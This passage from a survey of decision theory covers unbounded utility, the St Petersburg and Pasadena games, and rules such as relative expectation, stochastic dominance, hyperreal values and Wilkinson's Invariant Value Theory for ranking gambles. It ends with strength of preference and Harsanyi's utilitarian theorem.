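A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* thought that this concedes too much. The commenter argued that choosing by expected utility makes sense only if the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their expected values, and that bounding utility above and below can guarantee this. The claim holds for coin bets like McGee's. If utility is bounded and only finitely many bets affect the payoff no matter when the tossing stops, then the expected utility of the first N bets approaches that of the whole series as N grows. So if adding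 each bet raises expected utility, the whole series can't be a sure loss.

Yudkowsky answers that bounded utility has similar troubles. Suppose someone can take half a util today, or wait and be offered three-quarters of a util tomorrow, then seven-eighths the day after, and so on. Her utility never has to exceed 1, but if she always waits, she gets nothing. However, this example involves no chance. She goes wrong by never collecting, and there is no gamble that expected utility fails to rank.

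McGee grants that nobody will ever face infinitely many bets, but thinks it would be surprising if we could be rational only because our choices are finite in number. This objection doesn't apply to the St Petersburg gamble or Christiano's proof, since each involves a single gamble.

### Savage's axioms and Wakker's repair

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage had not foreseen that his axioms imply bounded utility, which he and Peter Fishburn discovered later (Wakker 1993, *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*).

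The argument relies mostly on the seventh axiom, P7, which extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Under P7, an act f is at least as good as an act g if f is at least as good as every outcome g could give, and f is no better than g if f is no better than any of those outcomes. Both parts apply within any event as well as overall.

To see why this rules out unbounded utility, let G be the St Petersburg gamble, and let H be the same gamble except that it pays 4 utils instead of 2 if the game ends on the first toss.

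1. H is better than G. They differ only if the coin stops on toss 1, and then H pays more. This follows from Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts depends only on the states where they differ.
2. G is better than any single outcome, since it is at least as good as its own shorter versions, whose expected utilities have no limit.
3. G is therefore better than every outcome that H could give, so by P7 it is at least as good as H.

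The first and third steps contradict each other. Without P7, Savage's axioms allow unbounded utility, but they don't guarantee that an agent prefers the act with higher expected utility when an act has infinitely many outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has the same gap because it covers only gambles with finitely many prizes.

Wakker instead blames Savage's requirement that preferences be complete over all acts, including G and H. Wakker knows of no sensible complete ordering of such acts when utility is unbounded. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, likewise traces the limit on utility to the huge set of acts that Savage's agent has to rank, together with a division of the possible states into infinitely many events, none of which she rules out.

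Wakker's own theorem therefore requires the agent to rank all acts with finitely many outcomes, but not every act with infinitely many. Each act she ranks must be exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. This excludes the St Petersburg gamble, which is better than all of them. Wakker adds a condition called truncation-continuity, which ensures that capping an act's best outcomes at a high enough level makes as little difference as we like, and so does raising its worst outcomes to a low enough floor. With fewer acts to compare, P7 would be too weak, so he replaces it with a version that divides the states into finitely many events and compares an infinite act with a finite one on all of them together.

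An agent who meets these conditions maximises expected utility. Her utility can be unbounded, but every act she ranks has a finite expected utility. Unlike Savage's original theory, these conditions allow her, for instance, to value every dollar equally while her future wealth follows a normal distribution, which gives some probability to sums of any size.

### Choosing from a menu

Shapley (1976), in *Lotteries and Menus*, argues that the St Petersburg gamble has little to do with whether utility can be unbounded, because valuing every dollar equally can look just as absurd when the prizes are limited. Suppose the gamble pays 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n, but nothing if it comes after toss 100. Its expected value is $100, so someone who values every dollar equally would pay up to $100 for it, although she has only a 1 in 64 chance of winning more than that.

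In his view, the logical challenge to unbounded utility arises even without a lottery, when someone picks an outcome from a menu. He illustrates this with a game called "Blank Check". Yudkowsky reduces McGee's bets to a similar choice, in which you name any whole number and receive that much money. There is no best choice, because a larger number would always have been better.

This difficulty affects any menu without a best item, even if utility is bounded. Someone with utility x/(x + 100,000) for x dollars would also regret not having asked for more. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate a difference between the two cases with an offer to live for any finite time you like. If the utility of a longer life approaches a limit, you can get as close to it as you like by naming a large enough number. If utility rises without limit, no answer is close to the best, and we can say only that asking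 for two years is better than asking for one. So the menu shows that an agent with unbounded utility may have no best choice, but it doesn't show that her preferences contradict each other, as Christiano's proof does.

### Keeping to gambles with finite expected utility

Wakker's theorem suggests a general defence of unbounded utility, which is to rank only gambles whose expected utility is finite. The agent discussed earlier values each planet at one util and thinks that there are exactly n planets with probability 1/2^n. The table shows what happens if her probabilities stay the same but her utility grows faster.

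| Utility of n planets | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| n | 2 |
| n² | 6 |
| 1.9^n | 19 |
| 2^n | infinite |

All four functions are unbounded, but only the last grows as fast as the probabilities fall.

The restriction also fits well with ordinary reasoning. A mixture of finitely many gambles with finite expected utilities has a finite expected utility. Expected utility also stays finite when the agent learns something to which she gave a positive probability. If she learns something that she thought had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, the expected number of planets can rise to at most 2,000. Only mixtures of infinitely many gambles can fall outside the permitted set, as the St Petersburg gamble does even though each of its prizes is finite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms need only finite mixtures, while Christiano's dominance condition concerns infinite ones.

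Even so, the agent's attitude to capped gambles doesn't fully determine her attitude to uncapped ones. In Cassese's theory, an act's value is its expected utility plus a possible extra amount, called a bubble, which is zero whenever the act's utilities are bounded. An agent could rank every capped version of the planets gamble by its expected utility and still value the uncapped gamble at 3 utils instead of 2. Wakker's truncation-continuity rules out such bubbles.

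Some defenders go further and allow only beliefs that give positive probability to finitely many outcomes. One reader of Christiano's proof suggested that physics might ensure this, if the part of the universe we can affect can hold only so much information. But then some outcome is the best one, and utility is bounded. Others suggested that there are infinitely many possible outcomes, but that a person can have beliefs about only finitely many at a time. Christiano asks how this would apply to his parents when they decided how to raise him. Their choice affected what he would do in every situation he might face, so if there are infinitely many such situations, their choice had infinitely many possible outcomes.

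He agrees that we may reject the premise that someone has preferences over all probability distributions. His main reply to this defence is that limiting preferences to some distributions doesn't help an agent if the limit excludes her real situation. He thinks his own uncertainty about the world already resembles a St Petersburg gamble if we measure value by the number of happy people. Using utility linear in population, he tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress and the harm if a hostile AI took over the world, but could get no coherent answer.

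If every option leaves an agent with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a St Petersburg gamble, then every option has infinite expected utility, and she can't decide whether to cross the road by comparing expected utilities. De Blanc's theorem shows that a similar failure occurs when an agent gives some probability to every computable possibility.

Her beliefs could still avoid the infinite expected utilities that Christiano fears. Suppose she thinks that the St Petersburg prize for toss n has only a 1/n² chance of being genuine. The gamble's expected utility is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 utils. This requires little scepticism, since she still gives the prize for toss 100, worth more than 10^30 utils, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being genuine. If the chance were 1/n instead, the sum would again be infinite. In the discussion of the proof, one participant guessed that a sound way of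 forming beliefs might make long St Petersburg games unlikely enough to keep the sum finite, but nobody derived this. For those who keep unbounded utility anyway, Christiano thinks the most appealing option is to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, which would mean replacing much of decision theory.

These results don't affect comparisons between single outcomes. Measured from C, the prize for toss 20 is still worth twice the prize for toss 19, because gambles with only a few outcomes determine every ratio of utility differences. Christiano allows that unbounded utility may describe someone's choices in limited settings, but denies that it can describe preferences over all gambles, including infinite ones like the St Petersburg gamble.

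## Rules for comparing gambles with infinite or undefined expected utility

Someone who keeps unbounded utility and allows gambles like the St Petersburg gamble needs a way to rank them other than by expected utility. Most proposed rules still use expected utility when it is finite, and extend it to further cases. We can test each rule on the same comparisons. Let G be the St Petersburg gamble, and let C again have utility 0.

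- G against G + 1, the same gamble with every prize raised by 1 util.
- G against a half chance of G, with C otherwise.
- The Pasadena game against a sure outcome.

Every gamble in the first two pairs has infinite expected utility, although one gamble in each pair is obviously better. The Pasadena game's expected utility is undefined.

### The Pasadena game

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek invented this game in 2004. As in the St Petersburg gamble, the payoff depends on which toss of a fair coin first lands tails, but here gains alternate with losses.

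| First tails on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Utility | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 | −32/3 |
| Utility × probability | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 |

If we add the last row from left to right, the total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. But we could also take one gain and then two losses each time:

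1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Each gain minus the loss that follows it is half the gain, so the series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series and adds up to about 0.347. The gains alone add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so we can get any total by choosing the order of the terms.

Hajek and Nover argue in *Perplexing expectations* that the Pasadena game is even more troublesome than the St Petersburg gamble G. Every order of summation gives G an infinite expected utility, so we can at least say that G is better than any sure outcome. The Pasadena game has no expected utility, so we can't use expected utility to compare it with a sure outcome, or even with a second play of the same game. Any option that includes even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the Pasadena game also has an undefined expected utility.

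### Comparing gambles state by state

In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed that we stop giving each gamble a value of its own and look at the difference between two gambles in each state of the world. The relative expectation of A over B is

Σ p(s) × [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

where s runs over the states and p(s) is the probability of each. A is better if the sum is positive. When both gambles have finite expected utilities, the sum is just the difference between them.

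If the same coin determines the prizes of G and G + 1, the difference is 1 util however many tosses there are. The relative expectation is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so G + 1 is better by exactly 1 util. For the second comparison, let an extra coin decide whether the half chance of G yields G's prize. The two gambles pay the same if it does, and G pays 2^n utils more if it doesn't. The relative expectation is infinite, so G is better than a half chance of itself by more than any finite amount. Relative expectation also ranks the Pasadena game 1 util below a version with every prize raised by 1. But if we compare the Pasadena game with a sure 0, the differences are the prizes themselves, so the sum is undefined again.

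The rule also depends on the two gambles sharing their states. Suppose one coin determines the prize of G and another, independent coin determines that of G + 1. If the first coin stops on toss m and the second on toss n, the difference is 2^n + 1 − 2^m. The positive differences contribute +∞ to the expectation and the negative ones −∞, so the expected difference is undefined. It seems odd that the rule can no longer rank the gambles just because they use separate coins.

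Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, uses a stronger version that Colyvan and Hájek, and also Christopher Meacham, had suggested. It ignores the actual states and lines up the outcomes of each gamble from worst to best. We then compare the worst 1 per cent of one gamble with the worst 1 per cent of the other, and so on. G + 1 is again better than G by exactly 1 util, whatever coins we use. For G and a half chance of G, the outcomes line up like this:

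| Part of the distribution | Probability | G | Half chance of G | Difference × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst half | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Next quarter | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Next eighth | 1/8 | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Next sixteenth | 1/16 | 16 | 8 | 1/2 |

Every further row also adds 1/2, so the difference is still infinite. The comparison of the Pasadena game with a sure 0 remains undefined.

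Kenny Easwaran's principal values settle that comparison by fixing the order of summation. We replace every gain or loss larger than n utils with 0, calculate the expected utility, and take the limit as n grows. In the Pasadena game, later tosses bring larger gains and losses, so this method adds the terms in the order of the tosses and gives 0.693 utils. The game is therefore better than a sure half util and worse than a sure util. Easwaran's rule doesn't apply if moving the arbitrary zero of the utility scale would change the answer.

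### Stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney's rule, described earlier as a way to avoid recklessness, uses stochastic dominance instead of adding up utilities. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of utility and more likely to reach some level.

G + 1 dominates G, because raising every prize can't make any level harder to reach. G also dominates a half chance of G, since it is twice as likely to reach any level above zero. These comparisons don't depend on shared states or on an order of summation, but they don't measure how much better one gamble is than another, so G + 1 and G + 1,000,000 both simply dominate G.

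We can try to measure the gap between two gambles by charging a fee for the better one. G + 1 still dominates G after any fee below 1 util, which agrees with relative expectation. The two rules disagree about the second comparison, between G and a half chance of G. Relative expectation ranks G higher however large the fee, but G dominates the half chance only if the fee is at most 2 utils. With a fee of 3 utils, the player has an even chance of ending up 1 util below zero, which can't happen with the half chance, so neither gamble dominates the other.

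Many simpler pairs also remain unranked. G always pays at least 2 utils, so it dominates a sure 2. It doesn't dominate a sure 3, because it pays only 2 half the time. The Pasadena game has a two-thirds chance of a gain and a one-third chance of a loss, so it neither dominates a sure 0 nor is dominated by it. Even a 50% chance of a million utils doesn't dominate a sure util. Stochastic dominance alone therefore permits choices that hardly anyone would defend, such as taking the sure util over that gamble.

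Tarsney answers that nobody faces a gamble in isolation. If we care about total value, we have to add each gamble's payoff to the value of everything else in the world, which is very uncertain. One option can then dominate another that it didn't dominate before. For example, if we add independent background value to both options, with the same Cauchy distribution as in the ancient Indus Valley example, G dominates a sure 5 utils, though still not a sure 10. We can rank more pairs when we are more uncertain about the background, so whether we can rank two gambles depends on how uncertain we are about things that neither gamble affects.

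### Hyperreal expectations

Toby Ord, in *Evaluating the Infinite*, blames a number system with only one positive infinite value. The hyperreal numbers include many infinite values of different sizes, as well as infinitesimals, which are nonzero but closer to zero than any ordinary positive number.

Each hyperreal number corresponds to an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The number 5 is the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, and an infinite number called ω is the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. We add and multiply sequences term by term, so 2ω is 2, 4, 6, …, and 1/ω is 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which is infinitesimal. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its sequence is greater at a large set of positions. A choice of large sets has to follow these rules:

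- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- Of any set and the set of all remaining positions, exactly one is large.
- A set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets.

Mathematicians call such a choice a free ultrafilter. The rules allow many of them. For instance, either the odd or the even positions must be large, but we can choose which. Nobody can write out a complete choice, since proving that one exists requires the axiom of choice.

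To evaluate a gamble, we add up its contributions one at a time and treat the sequence of running totals as a hyperreal number. Adding G's contributions toss by toss gives running totals of 1, 2, 3, …, so G is worth ω. For G + 1, toss n contributes 1 + 1/2^n, and the total is ω + 1 − 1/2^ω, so G + 1 is better than G by 1 util less an infinitesimal. A half chance of G is worth ω/2, so G is better by ω/2 utils.

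Ord himself sums over the utility levels 1, 2, 3, … rather than over the tosses. Only the levels 2, 4, 8 and so on add to the sum for G, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. G is then worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite, but so much smaller than ω that any ordinary positive chance of a prize worth ω is better than G.

With this method, the comparison of G with G + 1 depends on the ultrafilter. The raised prizes are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. At most levels we have counted the same number of prizes from each gamble, so G + 1 is ahead by almost 1 util. But at levels 2, 4, 8 and 16 we have just counted a prize from G, and the matching prize from G + 1 comes one level later, so G + 1 is slightly behind. If the powers of two form a large set, then G + 1 comes out infinitesimally worse than G, even though it pays more wherever the coin stops. Ord counts a claim as definitely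 true only if it holds for every ultrafilter, so by that standard this method can't establish that G + 1 is better.

He recognises that adding by utility level doesn't handle shifted or doubled prizes properly, and suggests adding from the worst outcomes to the best instead, stopping when a probability of 1/ω remains. The table compares the three methods. In each row, V is the value that the method gives to G.

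| Order of summation | G + 1 | G with every prize doubled | Half chance of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| By toss | V + 1, less an infinitesimal | 2V | V/2 |
| By utility level | V + 1 or V, less an infinitesimal | 2V − 2 | V/2 |
| From worst to best | V + 1, less an infinitesimal | 2V | V/2 − 1/2 |

Only the first row has all the values we would expect. The other two methods depend only on the probability of each prize, and no such method can give all of these values. A half chance of the doubled gamble pays 4 utils with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the same as G with the half chance of 2 utils replaced by a half chance of nothing, so it should be worth 1 util less than G. But if doubling the prizes doubles the value and halving the chance halves it, it should be worth the same as G.

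The values of some gambles depend much more heavily on the ultrafilter. Suppose the tosses of a game contribute 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, giving running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The game is worth (ω + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter counts the odd positions as large, and −ω/2 if it counts the even positions as large. An arbitrary choice would then determine whether we should pay any price to play or any price to avoid playing. If we accept only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, we get the same ranking as from a simpler rule with no infinite numbers, which ranks one gamble above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The hyperreals then add a measure of how much better it is. Ord grants that they don't remove the regret discussed earlier, because G is still worth more than any prize it could pay.

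A larger system, the surreal numbers, is useful when a single outcome has infinite utility. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) uses it to show why an even chance of an infinitely good outcome or 10,000 utils is better than an even chance of the same outcome or nothing. The paper's theory covers only finitely many states, so it doesn't evaluate G.

### Preferring one of two gambles with the same probabilities

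Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that the conflict in the table doesn't depend on any particular way of adding. They assume that an agent prefers one gamble to another if it yields more in every state by at least some fixed amount. They also assume that if she is indifferent between two gambles, she is willing to swap one for the other whatever else she holds, and that she is also indifferent to making several such swaps together. Under these assumptions, she can't always be indifferent between two gambles that give the same prizes with the same probabilities.

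Their example uses three gambles, X, Y and Z. Z is an ordinary St Petersburg gamble, and an extra fair coin determines how X and Y depend on Z.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | twice Z's prize | 2 |
| Y | 2 | twice Z's prize |
| X and Y together | twice Z's prize, plus 2 | twice Z's prize, plus 2 |
| Two copies of Z | twice Z's prize | twice Z's prize |

X pays 2 utils with probability 1/2. Otherwise it pays twice Z's prize, which is 4 utils with an overall probability of 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. X therefore has the same prizes and probabilities as Z, and so does Y.

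1. Suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Z, and between Y and Z.
2. She should then be indifferent to swapping one copy of Z for X and another for Y.
3. But after both swaps she has 2 utils more wherever the coins land, so she must prefer the result.

If she can rank them all, at least one of X and Y must therefore be better than Z. X and Y differ only in whether heads or tails brings the large prize, so if she treats them alike, each must be 1 util better than Z. Adding toss by toss gives the same answer, because for each n the average of X's two possible prizes is 2^n + 1, which is 1 more than Z's prize. X is therefore worth ω + 1 minus an infinitesimal. Russell's lotteries over happy lives, which raised a problem for separability, follow the same pattern.

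This preference conflicts with stochastic dominance. Raising each of Z's prizes by half a util produces a gamble that stochastically dominates X, because X and the original Z offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. But if X is worth 1 util more than Z, the agent prefers X to the improved gamble.

We could avoid the conflict by rejecting the assumption about swaps. It lets someone collect utils from several gambles at once, like money, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about choosing one gamble and receiving one outcome. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets X or Y, the result has the same probabilities as Z, and no contradiction follows. The assumption is more natural when utility measures something that adds up, such as the total value of many lives.

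We could also accept that preferences depend on more than probabilities and utilities. Christiano's proof would then fail, because his gamble is better than itself only if we count any two gambles with the same probabilities as one gamble. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues develop this approach in *When No Price Is Right*. They give each gamble a hyperreal value, which may be infinite or infinitesimal, and show that the agent's trades respect dominance as long as these values add up properly and a dominating gamble always has a higher value. The agent doesn't need to think in hyperreal numbers, since these only represent the trades she would make. She also doesn't have to rank every pair of gambles. She might trade only when every member of a panel of experts would, which leaves a pair unranked if the experts disagree about it.

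### Does the value of the future have an expectation?

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Hayden Wilkinson (2026) argues that we always face one of these gambles if we care equally about everyone who will ever live, add up the value of their lives, and are neutral about risk. One argument for this is that somebody might someday play a Pasadena game for real stakes, and even a tiny chance of that makes the value of every option undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument. He thinks we must allow for every possible amount of value, but may not have to allow for every possible gamble.

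His main argument is a model of the distant future. Suppose our descendants settle many places so far apart that the expansion of the universe prevents any of them from affecting the others. Each of these clusters may die out or found new ones, independently of the rest. The total value is proportional to the number of years that all clusters exist, and the average year may turn out to be good or bad. Wilkinson represents the result with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

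p(v) = a/(b + |v|^1.5)

for some positive constants a and b. A total a hundred times as large is then only about a tenth as likely to be exceeded. Good futures worth up to V add about 2a√V to the expected value, which grows without limit as V does. Bad futures subtract just as much, so the expected value is undefined. If there is any chance that the model is right, the same goes for everything we do. We couldn't say that it is better to save a child's life than not to, or even that two breakfast cereals with the same effects are equally good.

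Wilkinson considers several doubts about the model. Civilisation might not be able to keep growing, or a disaster could destroy every cluster at once. He replies that we don't know either of these things, and any positive probability that they are false is enough for his argument. Another objection is that good and bad future lives are probably not exactly equally likely. He agrees, and considers a version of the game in which good or bad futures are more likely.

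Another difficulty is that the process he describes produces tails of this shape only if clusters establish new ones at exactly the rate at which they die out. If they die out faster, the expected total is finite. If they die out more slowly, they may last forever and make the total infinite, but he sets this possibility aside. The conclusion still holds, however, if we are uncertain about the rates. Suppose the rate at which clusters die out exceeds the rate at which they establish new ones by d per year. Each initial cluster then leads to an average of 1/d cluster-years. If we think every d between zero and some limit is equally likely, the average of 1/d is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* contains a similar result for a single civilisation with a constant but unknown risk of extinction.

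To compare such options, Wilkinson proposed what he calls Invariant Value Theory. We order each gamble's outcomes from worst to best, discard the same small probability ε from each end, and work out the expected value of the rest. The value of the gamble is the limit of this figure as ε shrinks to zero:

lim ∫ v(P) dP, with P running from ε to 1 − ε

Here v(P) is the outcome at a fraction P of the way from worst to best. In a stronger version, we first line up two gambles, then apply the formula to the differences between them. Under this version, G + 1 is better than G by 1 util, and saving a child's life is better by the value of that life, even when we add the Aquila game to both options. The symmetrical Aquila game has a value of 0.

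Wilkinson's case against Easwaran's principal values is weaker than it looks. The Aquila game's principal value is stable when we move the zero, although the working paper describes it as depending on where the zero is. If we move the zero by b₀ utils and exclude outcomes larger than n in size, the two tails no longer cancel exactly, but the error is only about 2a·b₀/√n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Wilkinson's method of discarding equal probabilities does help with lumpier gambles. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone wins or loses a St Petersburg prize, and she gets 1 util in addition. If we exclude outcomes larger than 1,024 in size, we keep the loss of 1,023 but drop the gain of 1,025, which lowers the result by about half a util. The same thing happens at every power of two, so the results have no limit, whereas Wilkinson's rule gives 1 util.

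The skewed Aquila game raises a more serious problem. If good futures are slightly more likely than bad ones, Wilkinson's rule gives infinite value to the game and to any reduction in the risk of extinction. Lowering that risk by one in a trillion is then better than any finite benefit that we could provide today with certainty. If bad futures are slightly more likely, it is infinitely better to raise the risk. Someone who lowers her estimate of the chance of good futures from 51 to 49 per cent must therefore reverse her view completely. Wilkinson accepts the infinite values and replies that any risk-neutral theory should give them, because the difference between two skewed games resembles a St Petersburg gamble. But accepting them is reckless in the same way as buying the devil's last ticket, and a reader who rejected that ticket has the same reason to reject the infinite values.

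The alternative is to let utility grow more slowly than value. In the Aquila game, utility could be the fourth root of the value's magnitude, with a minus sign for bad futures. This thins the tails of the distribution enough to make expected utility finite, although utility still has no upper or lower limit. A square root would not be quite enough. The fourth root restores all the ordinary comparisons, including those between a sure benefit and a lower risk of extinction. Wilkinson objects that we would be choosing our attitude to risk to suit the gambles we face, when we should form it from simple cases and then apply it to harder ones. If physicists gave us reason to expect even more extreme futures, the fourth root might no longer be enough, and we would have to become more cautious about ordinary gambles as well.

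## Strength of preference without gambles, and comparisons between people

If utility can grow as the fourth root of value, then the value of an outcome and its utility in gambles are different quantities. Economists have long argued about whether the strength of one person's preferences also differs from her utility in gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between A and an even chance of B or C. We might conclude that she prefers B to A as strongly as she prefers A to C, or only that she ranks the two options equally.

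### Two explanations of one choice

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble yields four oranges on average, so she is risk averse by the usual definition. She may want the first three oranges as strongly as the next five, in which case the risk itself doesn't bother her. Or she may want every orange equally strongly and give up one orange on average to avoid the risk. In both cases, her gamble utility for three oranges is halfway between those for none and eight.

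R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in 1957 that utilities derived from choices between gambles mix strength of preference with attitude to risk, so we can't read strength from them alone. Many other theorists share this view, including Gerasimou (2019) in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*. Daniel Ellsberg had objected in 1954 to treating gamble utility and strength of preference as the same, since the theory of strength of preference doesn't involve risk.

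John Harsanyi held that the utilities derived from a person's preferences among gambles should measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. A coin toss shows the appeal of his view. Suppose she ranks four outcomes W, X, Y and Z from best to worst. One option gives her W on heads and Z on tails, and the other gives her X on heads and Y on tails. If she chooses the first option over the second, she gains the difference between W and X on heads and loses the difference between Y and Z on tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, it seems that she should choose the first option exactly when she prefers W to X more strongly than Y to Z.

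A critic can reply that the first option also exposes her to the worst outcome, and she may dislike that risk in itself. According to Dyer and Sarin, Harsanyi's rule holds if and only if her ranking of differences on heads never depends on what she would get on tails. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's imply this condition, so someone can accept expected utility and reject Harsanyi's interpretation of it.

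### Measuring differences directly

We can avoid gambles by starting with judgments such as "I prefer A to B more than I prefer C to D". To get a scale from them, theorists assume roughly the following:

- Order: she can compare any two differences, and her comparisons are transitive.
- Reversal: if she prefers A to B at least as much as C to D, then going from A to B is at least as bad for her as going from C to D.
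- Concatenation: if the step from C to B is at least as large as the step from C′ to B′, and the step from B to A is at least as large as the step from B′ to A′, then the step from C to A is at least as large as the step from C′ to A′.
- Solvability: if one difference is larger than a second and smaller than a third, and the second and third start from the same outcome, then some outcome differs from that starting point by exactly the first difference.
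- No infinite differences: enough copies of a small difference exceed any larger one.

There is then a function f such that she prefers A to B at least as strongly as she prefers C to D exactly when f(A) − f(B) ≥ f(C) − f(D). Like u, her utility function for gambles, f is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. But these conditions don't require f to match u.

To build the scale for money, we could use the difference between $0 and $1,000 as the unit. We then ask for the sum that she prefers to $1,000 exactly as much as she prefers $1,000 to $0, and repeat the question from that sum. Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method also produces a sequence of equal steps, but it derives them from choices between gambles, whereas here she has to judge them by introspection. If there is always a further step, f has no upper limit.

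Dyer and Sarin concede that no observed choice can verify judgments about strength of preference. They consider asking what a person would pay to exchange outcome B for outcome A, and outcome D for outcome C, but this works only if the value of the money doesn't depend on which outcome the person has. Other researchers infer strength from how often people choose one option over another. If someone always chooses $5 over nothing and always chooses $5,000 over nothing, this method implies that the two sums are equally good.

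### Attitude to risk as a separate quantity

Once we have both f and u, we can separate the two reasons for avoiding a gamble. Write f′ for the slope of f and f″ for the rate at which the slope changes, and likewise for u. Dyer and Sarin show that

−u″(x)/u′(x) = −f″(x)/f′(x) + α·f′(x)

The left-hand side is the standard measure of risk aversion. The first term on the right measures how quickly the person's strength of preference for extra units declines, and α measures her aversion to risk itself. She is "relatively risk neutral" if α is zero.

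Two men can therefore make the same choices between gambles and differ in how strongly they prefer the prizes. Suppose both rank gambles by the average number of dollars, so u(x) = x. The first man's strength of preference is f(x) = x, so he prefers $1 million to nothing as strongly as he prefers $2 million to $1 million. The second man's is f(x) = √x, so he prefers $1 million to nothing as strongly as he prefers $4 million to $1 million. Both are indifferent between a sure million and an even chance of $2 million or nothing. But on the second man's scale of strength, the sure million is worth 1,000 and the gamble only about 707 on average, so he must like risk enough to make up the difference.

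Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that α must be the same at every level of wealth. They imagine a second good that serves only as a yardstick, so that x dollars and y units of the yardstick together have strength f(x) + y. If the amount of the yardstick never affects which money gambles she prefers, then, up to the choice of zero and unit,

u(x) = (1 − e^(−α·f(x)))/α, or u(x) = f(x) if α is 0.

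They take this to show that expected utility allows for both the value of money and an attitude to risk. Someone who doubts that strength of preference exists can still deny that such a measure could exist.

If their formula is right, we can infer little about strength of preference from a limit on gamble utility. Whenever α is positive, u stays below 1/α, even if f rises without limit. In every row of the table, strength of preference has no upper limit.

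| Strength of preference, f(x) | Attitude to risk | Gamble utility, u(x) | Upper limit of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | dislikes it (α = 1) | 1 − e^(−x) | 1 |
| ln x | dislikes it (α = 1) | 1 − 1/x | 1 |
| ln x | neutral (α = 0) | ln x | none |
| ln x | likes it (α = −1) | x − 1 | none |

This affects what we can infer from the woman who refused a trillion dollars to leave her town. One of her growth models was x/(x + 100,000), where x is the amount she gains. If w is her total wealth, this equals 1 − 100,000/w, which has the same form as the second row. So the bounded and logarithmic models could describe two women who want money equally strongly, only one of whom dislikes risk.

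We assumed earlier that money adds the same gamble utility wherever she lives, so under the bounded model her refusal showed that leaving was at least as bad as losing $50,000. Suppose instead that money adds the same strength of preference wherever she lives, and that this strength is logarithmic. Her refusal then shows that leaving is at least as bad as losing all but one cent, even though her choices between money gambles at home haven't changed.

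### Ranking strengths without measuring them

Gerasimou thinks that measurable differences demand too much. A parent may prefer school A to school B more than school C to school D without having any idea how many times more. The axioms also rule out some rankings that he finds perfectly reasonable. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, and ranks the strengths of her preferences like this:

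| Preference | a over d | b over d | a over c | a over b | b over c | c over d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank number | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No function f fits this ranking. The gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. If we add the gap between b and c to both, the gap between a and c should be larger than the gap between b and d, but she ranks them the other way round.

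Gerasimou therefore drops concatenation. His theory still requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of those preferences. The rank numbers in the table satisfy this, although the number for a over c is 4 rather than 3 + 2. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, provided that reversing a preference only changes the sign. So it makes no sense to call one preference twice as strong as another.

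It also makes no sense to ask whether such strengths have an upper limit, because replacing every number s with s/(1 + |s|) preserves the order and puts all the numbers between −1 and 1. We can ask only whether some preference is the strongest.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the utilitarian sum

The dispute matters most when we add up utilities across people. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the expected utility axioms, and so does the ranking of gambles by overall goodness. The second is a version of the Pareto principle, which says that a gamble is at least as good overall if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Given these assumptions, we can choose a unit for each person so that the overall ranking follows the expected sum of everyone's gamble utilities.

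Harsanyi saw his theorem as a justification of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that utilitarians add up wellbeing, and the theorem doesn't connect wellbeing to gamble utility. John Weymark added that the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent people's preferences. The cubes of the utilities represent the same preferences, but with those numbers the formula is no longer a sum.

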